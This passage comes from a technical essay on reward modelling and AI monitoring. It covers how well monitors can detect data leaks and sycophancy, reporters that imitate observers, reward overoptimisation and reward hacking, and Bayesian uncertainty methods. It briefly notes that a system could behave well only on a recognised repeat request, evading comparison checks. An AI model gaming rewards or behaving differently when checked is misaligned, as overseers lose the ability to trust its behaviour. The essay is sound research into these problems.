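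The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of good and bad traces limits a monitor's evidence as well as its accuracy. If TV is 0.1, no monitor can exceed a balanced accuracy of 55%. On 200 traces, half of them bad, even the best possible monitor's log evidence would exceed that of guessing by at most 14 nats on average. If TV is zero, any advantage over guessing is due to chance.

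Xu tested monitors on an assistant that sometimes states another customer's personal details. When the right and wrong details were drawn at random from the same pool, TV was 0 and nine language models scored about 50%, the best possible result. In another version, the wrong detail was always of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. TV was then 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%, but the language models averaged 60.9%. Telling seven of them to check the detail's type raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A search guided by model evidence might find such improvements, because they are within the limit set by TV.

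Raising the bound requires more information. Xu reran the same request with the other customer's data changed and gave monitors a rule for comparing the two replies. The monitors then averaged 90.0%. Asking them to imagine the second run instead left them at 50.4%.

Sycophancy has the same structure, because an answer that agrees with the user is sycophantic only if it would have changed with the user's opinion. In a test where every answer agreed with the user, monitors that saw only one answer scored 49.6%. When they were also given a comparison rule and a second run in which the user expressed the opposite view, they averaged 83.9%, though individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. A rater who sees only one answer has the same limitation, so a monitor can't learn to distinguish sycophantic agreement from other agreement using labels on single answers.

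Comparing runs has its own problems, because replies vary for harmless reasons. Monitors that compared only the requested detail missed 98.6% of the leaks that Xu placed elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that checked for any difference caught 90.4% of those leaks but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. A system could also recognise a repeated request and behave well only on the repeat.

### Data that separate the candidates

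To separate what raters value from their biases, a developer needs observations in which the two would produce different results. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's limit and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known. For program B, a team could give raters questions with checked solutions and pay them only for identifying the correct answer. Length would then have no value to them, so any effect of length on their choices would be a bias.

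Suppose this experiment gives a bias of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2. Under the earlier priors, the estimated value of length falls from 0.32 to 0.17, and its uncertainty falls from 0.71 to 0.27. More data of both kinds would reduce the uncertainty further. The calculation assumes that raters have the same bias in both tasks, which may be false if payment makes them read more carefully. The team can examine this assumption by varying the payment and seeing whether the bias changes, which is easier than examining a general claim about what people want.

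*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can shift what raters notice and reward, and that this shift can bias a reward model even when raters' errors are independent. Repeating some comparisons under different conditions would show which preferences are stable, though a stable preference can still be a mistake.

For monitors, the most useful labels come from cases where the truth is known but an observer would get it wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person operate the vault, try to deceive the others, and then label what really happened. In the example with 1,000 scenes, ten such cases would cancel the simulator's 56-nat advantage, because the simulator and the translator would then each have ten errors.

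This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough person who would check every trick the operator could have thought of. The latter fails only when the AI system uses a method that no person understands. AI assistants could help people understand and label more of these methods, but Christiano and colleagues warn that acquiring the system's knowledge this way might take far more computation than training the system did.

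*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on labels from several levels of oversight and telling it which level each label came from. Developers would then ask the model for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. The labels can expose a reporter that copies the weakest evaluators, but they can't show whether a reporter extrapolates correctly beyond the strongest evaluators, because no labels exist there.

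A candidate's internal workings are another source of data. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player who calls with a strong hand. In one possible program for her decision, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from her opponent's confident manner and calls if it is below one half, because she wants to flatter him by losing. Alice calls in both cases, but reading the code shows whether she wants to win the money or lose it.

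A developer can read a reward program in the same way, provided a variable called "correctness" measures correctness. With a neural monitor, interpretability researchers would have to find out whether the output depends on the predictor's representation of the diamond or on its forecast of what the camera will show.

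## Optimising a policy against the selected reward

A reward model can predict raters' choices accurately and still produce a bad policy. Raters usually compare answers from the base policy, which is the policy before training. Training then moves the policy towards the answers with the highest reward, which are rare in the comparisons. The evidence and a held-out set from the same comparisons therefore provide little information about those answers.

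### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection. The base policy writes n answers to a question, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the base policy measures how far this shifts the answers. Let F be the share of the base policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Selection makes that answer nFⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. Averaging the log of this ratio over the selected answers gives

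KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 5.9 nats. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) note in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* that the formula is in general only an upper bound.

The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers comes, on average, from the top 0.1% of the base policy's answers. The 200 comparisons in the running example contain 400 answers, so we would expect only 0.4 of them to be in that range. Suppose a reward program has a flaw that gives its highest scores to one answer in 1,000, and all of those answers are bad. There is a 67% chance that none of the 400 answers triggers the flaw, so that it has no effect on the program's likelihood. Best-of-1,000 selection would pick one of these bad answers 63% of the time. Training could make the policy produce only these answers, with a divergence from the base policy of only 6.9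 nats.

Selection also inflates scores when there is no such flaw. If quality and the reward model's errors follow independent normal distributions with the same spread, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. The best of 1,000 answers would appear to be 4.6 standard deviations above average in quality but would actually be 2.3 above, which is still a large improvement. Selection does harm when very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality.

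### Overoptimisation

The standard study of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They found that policies trained against a proxy tend to overoptimise it, which lowers the gold score. Yang and colleagues report an extreme case from their own training runs, in which a policy asked for a company that gives back to its community ended up repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". This answer scored 7.1 on the proxy and −0.9 on the gold model.

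More comparisons of the same kind may not help. Fluri and colleagues (2025) showed that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain one reason. If the reward model is misspecified, the parameters that best fit the base policy's answers are generally not the ones that best fit the trained policy's answers, even with unlimited data. For example, raters might like extra length up to 300 words and dislike it beyond that. Program B has a single length weight, which is positive when fitted to short answers, so it still rewards the policy for extra length past 300 words.

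Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift without collecting new labels. They retrain the reward model at several points during policy training, weighting each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the base policy to write both answers. They report that this produces better policies than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

The method loses precision quickly as the policy moves away from the data. If the current policy were equivalent to best-of-2 selection, 200 weighted comparisons would carry about as much information as 113 unweighted ones, falling to 38 for best-of-4 and 7 for best-of-10. Flattening the weights reduces this loss but brings back some of the bias. The Bayes factor also loses its usual meaning, as it does with a weighted log-loss.

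### Accuracy among the best answers

Not all of a reward model's errors matter equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study a policy trained to maximise its reward minus β times its divergence from the base policy. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. They measure true quality by an answer's rank among the base policy's answers, from 0 to 1, and treat the learned reward as a reordering of these ranks. The trained policy's win rate against the base policy is then

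win rate = ∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du ÷ [β (exp(1/β) − 1)]

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of an answer with learned reward u. The exponential gives by far the most weight to answers with high learned reward. The divergence depends only on β, so different reward models can be compared at the same divergence. The table applies the formula to four of them.

| Order of the learned reward | Random pairs ranked correctly | Win rate at 0.3 nats | Win rate at 1.3 nats | Win rate at 3.6 nats |
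|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 100% | 72% | 90% | 99% |
| Reversed within the worst half | 75% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Reversed within the best half | 75% | 62% | 60% | 51% |
| Correct within the best tenth, reversed below it | 19% | 46% | 64% | 99% |

The two reward models that rank 75% of random pairs correctly would look equally good on held-out comparisons. If the raters' mistakes depend only on the true difference in quality, the two also have the same expected log-likelihood, so the evidence would not favour either on average. But under strong optimisation one is nearly perfect and the other is useless. The reward model in the last row ranks most random pairs incorrectly, but would still be an excellent choice at a divergence of 3.6 nats, roughly that of best-of-100 selection.

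The theory assumes that equally good answers always get the same learned reward, so it excludes flaws like the repeated phrases, where a bad answer scores higher than other bad answers. But these flaws matter for the same reason, since they put bad answers among those with the highest reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question, then revised it after seeing a pair of answers, adding criteria that distinguished them. The original rubrics ranked 40.3% of pairs of strong answers correctly, with ties counted as errors. Accuracy rose to 42.2% after revision on one pair from a weaker model, 45.8% after one pair from a stronger model, and 49.2% after four pairs from the stronger model.

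Policies trained with the revised rubrics also performed better. On medical questions, a policy trained with the original rubrics beat Qwen3-8B 21.7% of the time, while one trained with rubrics revised on four varied pairs of strong answers beat it 34.4% of the time. With the original rubrics, performance peaked early in training and then fell quickly. The revised rubrics delayed the fall. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so the experiment measures how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's.

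A team choosing reward programs by their evidence could run best-of-n selection with each leading candidate and ask raters to compare the winners. This doesn't bias the evidence, which is conditional on the pairs shown, as long as every candidate has to predict all the raters' choices. Fifty of these comparisons would probably reveal more about how safe a candidate is to optimise than another fifty random ones.

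### Evidence and posterior uncertainty

The evidence gives one number for each candidate, based on the data already seen. Bayesian inference also gives an uncertainty for the reward of each new answer, and this can warn the developer that an answer is unlike those in the data. In the Laplace approximation, both come from the curvature matrix A. If the vector v holds the slope of an answer's reward with respect to each parameter, the variance of that reward is

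vᵀA⁻¹v

Yang and colleagues compute this variance with Laplace-LoRA. They then subtract k times either the standard deviation or the variance from the reward before selecting an answer.

The two penalties act differently on program B, whose length weight is 0.66 per hundred words with a standard deviation of 0.2. An equally correct answer that is x hundred words longer than a typical one therefore has an extra reward of 0.66x with a standard deviation of 0.2x. The standard-deviation penalty changes this extra reward to (0.66 − 0.2k)x, so the longest answer still scores highest unless k is above 3.3. The variance penalty changes it to 0.66x − 0.04kx², which for k = 1 peaks at about 825 extra words and then falls. Only the variance penalty limits length, though the right k depends on the scale of the rewards.

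In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers, and a 70-million-parameter proxy learned from the labels. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, enough to study best-of-n selection up to 8.4 nats. Without a penalty, the gold score of the selected answers eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties improved the results considerably, the variance penalty perhaps slightly more. An ensemble, which averages several separately trained proxies, also clearly beat a single proxy, and adding the Laplace penalty improved the ensemble further. The paper's conclusion also claims a benefit for reinforcement learning, but the paper reports results only for best-of-n.

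A candidate can be unsafe even when uncertainty about it is low, because each posterior describes uncertainty about a program's parameters on the assumption that the program's structure is right. Program A has no length weight, so its posterior contains no uncertainty about the effect of length, however long the answer. Program B's posterior covers different values of the length weight but not the possibility that raters stop valuing length after 300 words.

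### Newer Bayesian reward models

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the prior into the form of the reward. Their model describes each answer by about 1,000 non-negative factors and multiplies each factor by a non-negative weight shared by all answers. Priors on the factors and weights push most of them towards zero. They trained the model by maximising a version of the variational lower bound on the evidence.

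Using 40,000 comparisons and a language model of 2 billion parameters, the new reward model reached 72.5% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. After the team reversed a quarter of the training labels, the new model scored 67.6% and the ordinary one 61.1%. The new model was also less sensitive to length. On a test set where the worse answers were deliberately longer, the correlation between length and reward was 0.123 for the new model and 0.488 for the ordinary one. In best-of-n tests with up to 405 answers, the new model's choices received higher gold scores than the ordinary model's.

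The complexity penalty may not explain these gains. The lower bound gives the penalty on each answer's factors a weight of 1, while Duan and colleagues use 0.00001. Reducing their weight tenfold left RewardBench accuracy at 72.7%, so the form of the model probably matters more than the strength of the prior. They also trained the new model at five times the baseline's learning rate. The best competing method, which penalises irrelevant information in the model's internal features, reached 71.2%.

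Duan and colleagues also trained policies on a larger version of the reward model. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers. They preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of judgements and the original policy's in 31%, and judged the other 18% to be ties. This suggests that the reward model is useful, but the experts did not compare the trained policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model. On eight standard benchmarks, each of the two policies trained this way improved on five and got worse on three.

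*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models. Two are ensembles, one of small networks on top of a shared language model and one of LoRA adapters. The third repeatedly switches off random parts of a single model and measures how much the reward varies. The fourth is a Bayesian linear head, which applies the Laplace approximation only to the final layer. The main score rises with confident correct rankings and falls with confident wrong ones. A ranking is confident if the two answers' reward intervals don't overlap.

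The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small networks after training on the UltraFeedback data set. The language model's size and earlier training affected the scores most, and the two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. The comparison did not include policy training, so a higher score may not lead to less overoptimisation.

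Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, let a developer change what a reward model favours without retraining it. The model reads a few example comparisons along with each new pair, and outputs a distribution over the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer. During training, a penalty pulls this distribution towards a uniform prior, less strongly when there are more examples. If N is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty, the loss on a training pair is lowest when the average predicted probability of the preferred answer is

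(1 + N/λ) ÷ (2 + N/λ)

With λ = 0.1, this is 91.7% for one example and 98.8% for eight. Hong and colleagues describe this as a guarantee against overoptimisation of the reward model. It stops the reward gap on training pairs from growing without limit, but the model can still rank unfamiliar answers wrongly, which is the main danger when a policy optimises against it.

Accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, slightly above the 70.2% of a fixed Bradley-Terry model. Hong and colleagues then used the model to train a policy on mathematics problems. The policy solved 53.8% of a 500-problem test, compared with 51.4% after training on a Bradley-Terry reward model and 50.4% after training on an exact check of the answers. Differences this small could be due to chance, and a version with λ = 0.5 reached only 50.2%. The ability to change preferences is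 also a risk, because the model followed examples that favoured harmful or dishonest answers up to 89% of the time.

### Keeping several candidates

A single candidate's posterior leaves out uncertainty about structure, but a developer can include some of it by keeping several candidates. The standard Bayesian method averages their predictions, weighting each candidate by its probability given the data. B's probability under BIC was about 94%, so averaging the rewards this way would give nearly the same reward as B alone and offer little protection.

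Averaging helps more when the data can't separate the candidates. Suppose another program, B300, rewards length as B does up to 300 extra words, but gives no further reward after that. If few of the compared answers differ by more than 300 words, the two programs have almost the same evidence. For an answer with 900 extra words, B adds 5.9 to the reward and B300 adds 2.0. Their average is 4.0, so the policy still gains from writing longer answers, but beyond 300 words it gains half as much as under B. If the developer uses the lower of the two rewards, the policy gains nothing beyond 300 words. The developer can use the evidence to choose which candidates to include when taking the minimum. Including A would remove the reward for extra length entirely, which would be too cautious if the evidence strongly favours B over A.

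The rewards need a common zero before a developer averages or compares them, because a constant added to all of one program's scores would look like disagreement with the other programs. *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that keeps each ensemble member's rewards centred on zero. A developer comparing short programs could subtract each program's score for the same reference answer from its other scores.

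A developer can choose one candidate reward model for each comparison instead of combining them. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes a router that picks one of four reward models to label each pair of answers from the policy. The router first learns each model's strengths from about 50,000 labelled comparisons. During policy training, it uses what it learned as a prior, samples an estimate of each model's usefulness from the posterior, and picks the model with the highest sample. Sampling lets the router occasionally pick less favoured models while still using only one per pair.

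On the benchmark AlpacaEval-2, a policy trained with the router beat its starting point 63.2% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the best single reward model and 60.8% for a majority vote of all four. But on unfamiliar kinds of comparison, a fixed version of the router was barely more accurate than the best single model (87.9% against 87.7%). These accuracy tests also left out every pair that all four models ranked wrongly, so they could not measure shared errors. During training, the router's feedback comes from the policy's own loss, which is low when the policy already agrees with the label, so the router can come to select a reward model that shares the policy's mistakes more often.

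Shared errors limit every method of combining candidates. Suppose three reward models each misrank 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misranks 10.4%. If half of each model's errors are common to all three, the vote misranks 13.1%, and adding more such models cannot bring the error rate below 10%. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because it moves the policy towards answers that all the models overrate. Yang and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that a policy can overoptimise all the members of an ensemble at once.

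Programs from one evolutionary search are especially likely to share errors, because they descend from a few common ancestors and were fitted to the same judgements. Running separate searches with different raters and starting programs would make the programs' errors less alike. But if all the raters mistake length for quality, the programs will probably all reward length, and their agreement will make the estimated uncertainty too low.
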